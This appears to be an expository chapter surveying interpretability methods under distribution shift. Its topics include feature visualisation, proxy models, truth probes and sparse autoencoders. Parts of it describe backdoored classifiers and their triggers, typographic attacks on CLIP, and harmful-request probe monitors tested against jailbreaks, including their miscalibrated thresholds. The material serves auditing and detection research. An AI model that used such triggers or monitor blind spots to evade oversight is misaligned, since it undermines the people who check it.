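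An interpretation can also fail on part of a single dataset. A forum post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes a feature that seemed important for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Intervening on it changed the model's answers on average, but the feature's activations showed that it was involved only when the two names came in one particular order.

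The average effect of an intervention is

average effect = Σ (share of slice s) × (effect on slice s)

where the slices are groups of inputs that together make up the dataset. If half the sentences have each order, an effect of 2 on one half and 0 on the other gives an average of 1, the same as an effect of 1 everywhere. The post gives another example, in which researchers steered a model's answers by adding a vector to its activations. The average answer changed smoothly in the intended direction, but a significant fraction of individual answers moved the opposite way.

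Distribution shift can change an average effect by changing how common each kind of image is. Suppose that erasing the grass from a photograph lowers the probability of "cow" by 0.9 when the cow is small and has no effect when it is large. If the cow is small in 5% of the probe photographs, the average effect is only 0.045, and a researcher might conclude that grass hardly matters. In a dataset where the cow is small in 80% of the photographs, the average would be 0.72.

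Even this calculation assumes that the effect within each slice stays the same. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that a feature may function differently in contexts where a familiar correlation, such as that between gender and profession, no longer holds. The forum post recommends reporting the variance of an effect as well as its average. In the discussion below the post, its author warns against testing slice after slice until one looks different, since some will by chance.

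### Which data to use

The two main studies seem to give conflicting advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset similar to the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend several datasets. A similar dataset makes sense for finding out what a unit does on the kind of images it was trained on. A scene classifier's response to a close-up of a horse may reveal little about how it recognises pool halls. But a similar dataset also contains the same spurious cues, which is why top-activating examples could not distinguish cow units A and B, whereas photographs showing cows and grass separately could. A label that changes between datasets can therefore reveal an ambiguity that the training data would not show.

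If an explanation is meant to predict behaviour on new data, the probe images should also include some that resemble that data. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that an explanation can be used only for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. If so, an explanation based on recipe photographs should not be applied to a shop's catalogue without further testing.

Ranking a unit's top examples separately for each dataset keeps each dataset's pattern visible, while a single ranking of the combined data can hide one. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that its results may avoid the BERT illusion partly because it used a diverse collection of texts and each unit's top examples came from at least two sources, but it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. In the BERT study, the activations of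 the top ten sentences from two datasets overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one dataset had higher activations than all ten from the other, so a combined top ten would have come entirely from one dataset.

Nor does a larger sample from the same source solve the problem. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far a label's measured accuracy can be from its true accuracy. With n random images and C candidate labels, the error for every label is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

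√( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 images, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3 percentage points. But "true accuracy" here means accuracy on the distribution that the images came from. A million recipe photographs would make the error tiny for recipe photographs but provide no guarantee for the catalogue. Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is by repeatedly resampling the probe dataset, and this method has the same limitation.

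Synthesised images can depend on the dataset as well. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, applied feature visualisation to classifiers of tissue microscope images and describe the results as "model- and dataset-specific". Their activation atlases depend on the data most directly. To make one, they ran a dataset through the network, grouped similar activations, averaged each group and synthesised an image to match each average. A kind of tissue missing from the dataset would have no group of its own. They did not make atlases of the same network from different datasets, so the size of the effect is unknown.

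The researchers measured how much the interpretation depends on the viewer. Four pathologists sorted images into nine tissue types, and they calculated the pathologists' agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.75 for real scans, 0.58 for images from the atlas and 0.31 for visualisations of the class outputs. Even with the network and the dataset fixed, the pathologists often disagreed about what a synthesised image showed.

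## Can visualisations reveal that a classifier will fail on shifted data?

Synthesised images could be a useful warning if faulty classifiers produced noticeably different images from sound ones, even though people may disagree about what an image shows. To test this, researchers need classifiers whose faults they already know. In the most direct test, *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) compared 12 normal ResNet-50 classifiers, which differed only in the random numbers used in training, with 24 that had known faults.

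Ten of the faulty networks had obvious faults. Nearly all of them were noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs, so an auditor could find them without any visualisation. The other 14 had subtler faults that show mainly on unusual inputs:

- Six had a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. Their accuracy was within about one percentage point of normal on ordinary photographs and near zero on photographs containing the trigger.
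- Four had learned from photographs that sometimes or always had the number of the correct class printed in the corner, which is a spurious cue.
- Three had never seen one of the classes, such as backpacks, and got every photograph of it wrong.
- One had learned from photographs with blurred faces. It lost less than a point of accuracy overall but did much worse on harmonicas, which people hold to their mouths.

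### Measuring whether a visualisation looks abnormal

Denain and Steinhardt tested one kind of feature visualisation, the caricature. This is an image synthesised to reproduce, in exaggerated form, a layer's response to a given photograph. If f(x) is the list of activations that photograph x produces in the layer, the caricature is

c = arg max f(x′) · f(x), over all images x′

The product is large when x′ strongly activates the same units as x. The researchers also tested four kinds of heat map, which mark the parts of a photograph that contributed most to the label.

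To decide whether a visualisation was abnormal, they made it for the same photograph with the faulty network and with each of the 12 normal ones. The anomaly score is

A = (average distance from the faulty network's image to the normal ones) / (average distance between two normal ones)

A score of about 1 means that the faulty network differs from the normal networks no more than they differ from one another. The researchers measured distance with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look to people. They averaged the scores over 50 ImageNet photographs and, for caricatures, over seven layers as well. They counted a fault as detected if the faulty network's average score exceeded every normal network's. This test would wrongly flag a thirteenth normal network roughly one time in 13.

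The table shows how many networks each method detected. Guided Grad-CAM, the fourth heat map, had the same results as Grad-CAM.

| Fault | Networks | Caricatures | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
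| Faces blurred in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The caricatures' success with backdoors is impressive because the 50 photographs were ordinary and contained no triggers. That success depended on averaging over layers, since no single layer detected all six networks and two of the seven detected none. The result for spurious cues is much weaker. If four normal networks each had a one in 13 chance of being flagged, at least one would be flagged about 27% of the time.

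None of the methods detected the missing classes. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that classes share most of their features, so removing one class barely changes what the network learns. A network's hidden layers can therefore look normal even if it misclassifies every image from a missing class, such as backpacks.

### Finding the inputs that cause trouble

An auditor also needs to know when a network will fail. Denain and Steinhardt took 40 ordinary photographs and 40 that exposed the fault, such as photographs with a backdoor trigger. They measured the probability that a random photograph from the second group had a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Chance is 50%, and with this many photographs a result between 40% and 60% can't be distinguished from chance.

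Across all the methods, 54% of the results fell in that range, and only 31% were above 70%. For caricatures alone, about two thirds were in the range. The heat maps picked out photographs with backdoor triggers almost perfectly (94–100%), but only one of the 28 caricature results for the spurious cue exceeded 70%, even though the troublesome photographs had the number printed on them.

The researchers designed these tests to be easy, so they regard a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it. An auditor rarely has a dozen normal copies of a network for comparison and is not given a set of troublesome photographs, which in practice are the hardest thing to find.

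One limitation is that the test uses an automatic distance in place of a human reader. A person might notice a faint digit in the corner that hardly affects the distance, or overlook a difference that increases it. Denain and Steinhardt looked at some of the images and found that their own impressions agreed with the scores, and two other versions of the distance gave similar results. Caricatures are also only one kind of visualisation. Each starts from a photograph, whereas activation maximisation can start from noise and might produce a cue that none of the 50 photographs contained. The researchers left such methods to future work.

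### Asking people to find the trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested methods of this kind with human judges. They used a ResNet-50 with 12 trojans (backdoors), all with triggers that people can recognise. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, others were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and the rest were objects that occur naturally in photographs. For example, a fork could make the network classify the image as a cicada.

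Synthesis should have an advantage here, because top-activating examples can't show a trigger that the dataset doesn't contain. The researchers compared nine methods. Four were versions of activation maximisation. Two of these maximised the output for the trojan's target class, and two maximised hidden neurons that strongly support that class. Most of the other methods were searches for patches that change a classifier's prediction when pasted into a photograph.

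The study had 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. No single method helped people to choose correctly more than 50% of the time on average. Allowing for lucky guesses, 50% corresponds to knowing the answer 43% of the time. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. Showing images from all nine methods gave the best overall result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

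The four versions of activation maximisation performed differently. One of the best methods used a small network to draw the image when visualising the class output. The versions that built the image from waves, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had done, were among the worst, even when they visualised the same class output. So an auditor could miss a trigger because of how the software represents images.

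Visualising hidden neurons was less effective than visualising the class output. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually detects a trigger through many neurons at once, and because the chosen neurons also respond to many features unrelated to the trigger.

In some ways the task was easier than a real audit. The researchers visualised only classes they knew were affected, while an auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have 1,000 classes to check and no list of eight possible triggers. Networks also tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which should make them easier to find than naturally learned faults. But Casper and colleagues warn against dismissing a method based only on a test with 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions.

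### Cues that nobody has mentioned

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports that spurious correlations are much easier to detect when people know what to look for. The researchers tested heat maps, scores for how much a class depends on a named concept, and lists of the training images that most influenced a decision, but not feature visualisation. The classifiers worked on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. Some relied on one of three spurious cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

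The researchers made sure that each faulty classifier really relied on its cue. They added the cue to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes, and measured how often it switched to the class that went with the cue:

spurious score = P(answer becomes the cue's class when the cue is added)

A faulty classifier had to score above 0.85, and a normal one below 0.1 for every cue.

Heat maps and concept scores revealed the problem when the researchers knew about the tag or the stripes and examined images containing them. When they examined only images without the cue, as someone unaware of it would, the explanations of faulty and normal classifiers were too similar to give a clear warning. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. Heat maps also gave false alarms by highlighting the tag for classifiers that did not rely on it.

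In one study, 200 people saw the predictions of a dog classifier, usually with an explanation, and said whether they would recommend using it. The table gives the median answer, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The "warned" group knew there might be a spurious cue.

| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
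| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led people to reject the faulty classifier unless those people had been warned, and then only concept scores did. Even without a warning, though, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, which suggests that they raised doubts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues.

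### Weaknesses predicted from visualisations

There are also cases in which researchers noticed a possible weakness in a visualisation and then confirmed it on new inputs. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, give several, including the noodles that made frying pans look like woks to a classifier. Their atlas attaches to each synthesised image an estimate of the classes it supports. For activations h at one position in a photograph, the estimate for a class is

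support = h · ∂(class score)/∂h

which approximates how much those activations contribute to the class's raw score.

To see how the classifier distinguished snorkellers from scuba divers, the researchers looked for images that supported one class more than the other. The images that favoured "scuba diver" showed something round, shiny and metallic, which also supported "steam locomotive". The researchers inferred that the classifier was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. They correctly predicted that adding part of a locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller would change the classifier's answer to "scuba diver".

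They made a similar prediction from a feature that seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the classifier's answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

The researchers then tried ten patches for each kind of change on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches produced the predicted answer about 40% of the time, or about half the time with the best patch size and the best corner of the photograph. These are real successes, because the researchers made a specific prediction before altering the photographs, and few people would think to test a whale classifier with baseballs.

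It is less clear how often such predictions succeed. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that some comparisons between classes suggested no patches, and that some of the synthesised images had little or no effect as patches. They tested only one network. A pasted baseball is also an artificial shift, so the success rate is weak evidence of a classifier's accuracy on, for example, whales photographed in murky water.

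OpenAI researchers studying CLIP, a model that matches images with text, predicted that written words might fool it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears literally or as a symbol. It also reports that Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed trying to fool it with written words, and his colleague Chelsea Voss confirmed that this worked.

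In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a picture of a meerkat has the word "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that a handwritten note also made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod, and that dollar signs activated a finance neuron and made it classify a poodle as a piggy bank.

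Studying CLIP's neurons clearly helped the team understand this weakness, but their understanding did not come from synthesised images alone. The team found the first neuron of this type, which responds to Spider-Man, by looking at top-activating examples.

Visualisations can also help to explain errors that researchers have already found. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, started with photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. They looked for features whose presence or absence was associated with the errors, then used visualisations to identify them. They took the features from a second network, trained to resist adversarial examples, because such networks give clearer visualisations.

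For photographs of purses, the error rate was 30.9% overall but 41.8% when one feature was weak. The visualisations suggested that it was a buckle. For monasteries, the error rate rose by 24.8 percentage points when greenery was missing. The researchers had not predicted these errors from visualisations, and they measured the error rates on ImageNet's training photographs. They describe the relationship as a correlation, so purses without buckles may be harder to recognise for some other reason.

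The visualisations did make the errors easier to understand. They combined the photographs that activated a feature most strongly, heat maps, and photographs altered to strengthen the feature. Each of 14 machine-learning practitioners looked at two groups of photographs, and all could describe the relevant features in at least one group. One noticed that the classifier seemed to be using hair to recognise seat belts. In a separate study of crowd workers, 43% of answers rated the heat maps most useful, 18% the altered photographs, and 32% both. A practitioner could test one of these descriptions as a prediction by measuring the error rate on new photographs of monasteries in deserts or snow.

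### A pneumonia classifier at another hospital

Classifiers that do well on held-out data but worse elsewhere are well documented in hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

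Much of the high score came from telling the two sources apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. As a result, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. It ranks a pair correctly when the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it ties when both are from the same source. Counting a tie as half,

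AUC ≈ 0.91 × 0.80 + ½(0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 when they tried this. When they tested their network on each source separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The Indiana result is therefore similar to the network's performance within a single hospital, although it is imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

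The researchers confirmed the cause by training new networks on selected X-rays. When pneumonia was equally common in both sources, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 on held-out data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

The researchers looked for an explanation after the pneumonia network's performance had dropped, and found only a partial one. They trained a second network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, which it did almost perfectly for Mount Sinai and NIH, and made heat maps of its decisions. On some X-rays these highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Covering the token would probably not solve the problem, though the heat maps alone might suggest it would. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each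 enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The heat maps also came from the hospital network, so they show cues that the pneumonia network could have used, but not whether it used them.

The researchers found some differences only by looking through the X-rays themselves. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from its wards, and stored its images with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A classifier can therefore pick up spurious cues even within one hospital. Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of X-rays collected at the same institution over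 different periods.

Interpretation was more successful in another study of COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that classifiers lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Heat maps highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the images and other areas that radiologists do not normally use to diagnose COVID-19. The researchers also trained generators to make X-rays of people without COVID-19 look like X-rays of people with it, and the reverse. The generators altered the lungs, as they should, but often changed the markers too.

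This suggested that swapping the markers would affect the classifiers' predictions. When DeGrave and colleagues tried it, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose if they inserted a marker typical of the COVID-19 images and fell if they did the opposite. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

The study also shows why testing a classifier at one new hospital may not be enough. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both collections, a classifier could rely on it and still perform well at the new hospital.

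### When a visualisation looks normal

In each of these successes, the researchers saw something suspicious and then tested it. Finding nothing suspicious is much less useful. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a COVID-19 classifier by Bassi and Attux whose heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists consider important, but experiments still showed signs of bias in the dataset. A classifier can respond to both the lungs and a marker, so seeing the lungs highlighted does not rule out the marker.

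People still find visualisations reassuring. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a 2025 review, praises systems that highlight important lesions and says the highlighting gives doctors reliable support for their decisions.

A calculation shows how differently the two kinds of result should affect an auditor. Suppose that half of all classifiers rely on a spurious cue. A visualisation method raises suspicion about a quarter of these, which is the share that caricatures detected, and about one in 13 of the others. Then

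P(spurious cue | suspicious) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.077) ≈ 76%

P(spurious cue | not suspicious) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.923) ≈ 45%

A suspicious visualisation raises the probability from 50% to 76%, which is a good reason to run a test, while a normal-looking one lowers it only to 45%. These figures are rough because the detection rate comes from just four networks. For two classifiers with identical visualisations, like the cow units, the probability would not change.

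A normal-looking visualisation would be much more reassuring if the method that produced it detected nearly every fault. Caricatures detected all six backdoors but missed all three networks with a missing class. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect can't tell which of these detection rates applies.

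## Do explanations that fit a model on familiar data still fit it under distribution shift?

It is hard to measure whether a feature visualisation still describes a classifier on shifted data, because a picture makes no exact predictions. Some other explanations do. A researcher who wants to understand a network often simplifies it first, for example by discarding most of the numbers inside a layer. The result is a proxy model, which one can run on any input and compare with the original:

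faithfulness on dataset D = share of inputs in D on which the proxy and the model give the same answer

The model's accuracy is separate from how well the proxy fits it. Someone who trusts the proxy will be too pessimistic about the model if only the model generalises to new data, and too optimistic if only the proxy does. The second error is more dangerous. Most of the experiments use language models, many of them very small.

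### A proxy for a bracket matcher

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained a small network on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network predicted each symbol from the ones before it. The researchers scored it only on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, so correct predictions depended on symbols far back in the string.

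The network was a transformer, a design in which each position gathers information from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Position i computes a list of numbers called a query, qᵢ, and every position j computes a key, kⱼ. The share of its attention that i gives to j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

so a position attends most to the keys that best match its query. The network had two layers with one such mechanism, or head, in each. When Friedman and colleagues plotted the main directions of the queries and keys, they saw what looked like an understandable algorithm. The first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

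They then built proxies by simplifying the second layer in three ways:

- Fewer dimensions: they collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the directions that account for most of their variation, and kept only the first few of the 32.
- Clusters: they sorted the queries and keys into groups and replaced each one with the average of its nearest group.
- One-token attention: they gave all the attention to the single position with the best-matching key. This needs no data.

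The table compares the network with two of these proxies. "Familiar structures" are strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets occurred in training, but with different bracket types.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the network | Proxy with four dimensions | Proxy with one-token attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Perfect | Nearly 100% the same predictions | Faithful |
| Unseen structures | Nearly perfect | Diverges considerably | Faithful |
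| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Diverges | Slightly more accurate than the network |

The four-dimensional proxy underestimates the network, as the clusters did, because it fails on unseen structures that the network handles. One-token attention overestimates the network on deeper nesting. The network sometimes attends most to the right bracket there but also spreads attention over others and gets the answer wrong. The proxy removes this spread, so it predicts success where the network fails. Testing it only on unseen structures would not have revealed this error.

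The four-dimensional proxy also fails on ordinary held-out data, so the result for unseen structures is not purely an effect of distribution shift. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings from the same source as the training data, nearly all had unseen structures because so many structures are possible. The results for these strings were almost identical to those for the longer unseen structures. The proxy appears faithful only on the short strings that repeat a training structure. The deeper nesting is a clearer case of distribution shift.

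### Repeated names in computer code

The researchers repeated the experiment with larger networks that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the networks on Java functions, then tested them on new ones and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and counted only the characters that the full network predicted correctly. The simplified networks agreed with the full ones consistently more often on Java than on the unseen languages (p ≤ 0.005).

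The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a network can often predict from nearby characters. It was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. Reducing one head to 16 of its 64 dimensions lowered agreement on these repeated names to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on unseen languages. The head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the network copy what came next. The full network evidently uses more than 16 dimensions for this copying in an unfamiliar language.

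Friedman and colleagues found no visible gap in faithfulness when they tested simplified versions of a network on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the correct bracket. They also trained a network to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, then tested it on new combinations with the verb "jump", which it had seen only on its own. The network was about 99% accurate, and its simplified versions were as faithful as before. On longer instructions there was a small but consistent gap. So a simplified version that fails on one kind of new data won't necessarily fail on another. All these experiments simplified only one component at a time.

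### What a simplification leaves out

When the simplified versions in the bracket experiment made errors, they tended to choose a bracket whose depth differed from the right one by an even number. This suggests that they erred because they had lost some of the detail about the exact depth while keeping a coarser feature, whether the depth is odd or even.

An invented example shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose that two numbers describe each bracket. The first is +5 or −5 and gives odd or even depth, and the second is +1 or −1 and distinguishes brackets that the first cannot. The variances are 25 and 1, so a proxy that keeps only the first number retains 25/26, or 96%, of the variation. Suppose also that the model is always right, and that the proxy has to guess between two brackets whenever the first number is not enough. If the first number is enough for 98% of familiar predictions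 and 60% of new ones, then

familiar agreement = 0.98 + ½ × 0.02 = 99%

new agreement = 0.60 + ½ × 0.40 = 80%

The model's predictions depend on the second number in 2% of familiar cases and 40% of new ones. An explanation's 99% agreement with the model on familiar data does not reveal this difference.

Friedman and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, that a feature may account for little of the variation in a network's activations and still be important on unusual inputs. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two properties of a list of 32 binary digits: an easy one, the value of a single digit, and a hard one, whether four other digits added up to an odd number. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more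 of the variation in its last hidden layer. A plot of that layer's activations along their two main directions of variation showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no trace of the hard one. Someone looking at the plot might conclude that the network computed only the easy property.

Fitting the proxy to shifted data as well might reduce the problem. Friedman and colleagues expect clusters to be more faithful on deep nesting if the data used to form them includes it. But this requires already having the shifted data, and the proxy might still omit a weakly represented feature.

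### Probes for truth and harm

A linear probe, a simpler kind of explanation, is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, w · h, trained to detect one property. It is much like the concept vectors of Ramaswamy and colleagues. A probe that works on held-out data can look like evidence that the network represents the property itself.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. When they were tested on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," their AUC was about 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones.

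A probe can classify every statement without "not" correctly and every statement with "not" incorrectly. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. If a layer represents the product t × p, a probe trained where p = +1 will recover t there but −t where p = −1. For these sentences, t × p indicates whether the city and country belong together, which is a spurious cue for truth that matches the label in every training sentence, as grass might for cows. Poulis and colleagues found that a direction of this kind accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, compared with 10% for a direction that works with or without "not". By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probes handled negation well, but they still transferred poorly to statements that required several steps of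 counting or arithmetic.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes reached AUCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but a probe trained on one kind of lying fell to about 0.28 on factual statements. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the poor transfer does not show that the model lacks a general direction for truth. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), transfer between datasets remains difficult.

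Other probes have held up well. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes probes that detect when a language model has mixed up facts in its prompt. The researchers fitted each probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material. In all six models and under all three changes, the probe still detected errors better than the model's confidence did, by 0.100 on average (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two changes at once, it was still better in five of the six models.

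A probe with a good AUC can still work poorly as an alarm, because AUC measures only how well the probe ranks inputs, and an alarm also needs a threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests and found that a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. On a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

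How a probe represents its input also matters. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes probes that compare an input with a fixed set of anchor examples. When the data changed from one collection of mathematics problems to another, these probes reached an AUC of 75.3 out of 100, compared with 63.0 for ordinary probes. On a test involving unsafe content, the two types performed about equally well.

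### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of features, often called a dictionary. If these features correspond to the concepts that a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should not depend on spurious cues and should work better on shifted data than a probe built on the raw activations.

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that they expected probes using dictionary features to work better than ordinary linear probes under distribution shift, but found the opposite. They built both kinds of probe to detect harmful requests to a language model, then tested them on new datasets and new "jailbreaks", which are phrasings meant to get round a model's safeguards. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this shifted data. Probes using about 20 dictionary features were nearly perfect on held-out data but noticeably worse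 on the shifted data.

Part of the reason is that the dictionary loses information. The researchers trained a probe on activations rebuilt from the dictionary's features. With the original dictionary, this lowered performance by 0.0018 on held-out data and by 0.048 on shifted data, about 27 times as much. The loss would have seemed negligible in a test on familiar data alone.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly understates the dictionary's usefulness. Its features had helped them notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other spurious cues before training either kind of probe. Without that step, the ordinary probe might have relied on the question marks.

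*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on eight shifted datasets, some involving a change of language. The dictionary probes often did worse. To find out why, the researchers had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions sounded, then removed the less relevant ones. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the lowest-ranked feature concerned materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. For a third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Reading the descriptions can therefore help remove spurious cues, but not reliably.

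The usual search may miss the right features even when they exist. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. On the passages used for the search, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. Both did well on equations with missing values, but the features did badly on yes/no questions and the probe did badly on questions about celebrities. Other features in the same dictionary worked on these datasets, but the search on the original passages had not selected them.

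### New combinations of familiar concepts

A probe can fail even when every concept in the new data is familiar. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes this to networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Here is an invented case with three concepts in two dimensions:

cow = (1, 0), grass = (0.8, 0.6), sand = (0, 1)

The training photographs show either a cow on grass or grass growing in sand. Adding the directions gives (1.8, 0.6) for the first and (0.8, 1.6) for the second. The probe h₁ − h₂ has the values 1.2 and −0.8, so a threshold halfway between them, at 0.2, detects cows perfectly in these photographs. A cow on sand is at (1, 1), where the probe's value is 0, so the probe misses it. The network still represents the cow in the usual way, but the probe depended partly on the grass.

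*Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds that sparse autoencoders can also fail on new combinations in similar examples. Sparse coding succeeded. It runs a separate search on each input for a small set of concepts that add up to that input's activations.

### When the activations rotate

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why dictionaries become less faithful. A layer's activations are usually large in only a few directions. A dictionary learns those directions from familiar data, and a distribution shift can change them.

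To measure the change, the researchers take the r directions in which activations on the new data are largest, and the r main directions of the dictionary. Let Π_new and Π_dict be the matrices that project activations onto each set. The faithfulness gap is

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Projecting onto the dictionary's directions loses more of the new activations than projecting onto the best directions would. Lim and colleagues prove that this extra loss lies between two multiples of Δ²:

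(γ/2) Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ (β/2) Δ²

λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the average squared activations along each main direction of the new data, from largest to smallest. γ is λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁, and β is the largest λ minus the smallest.

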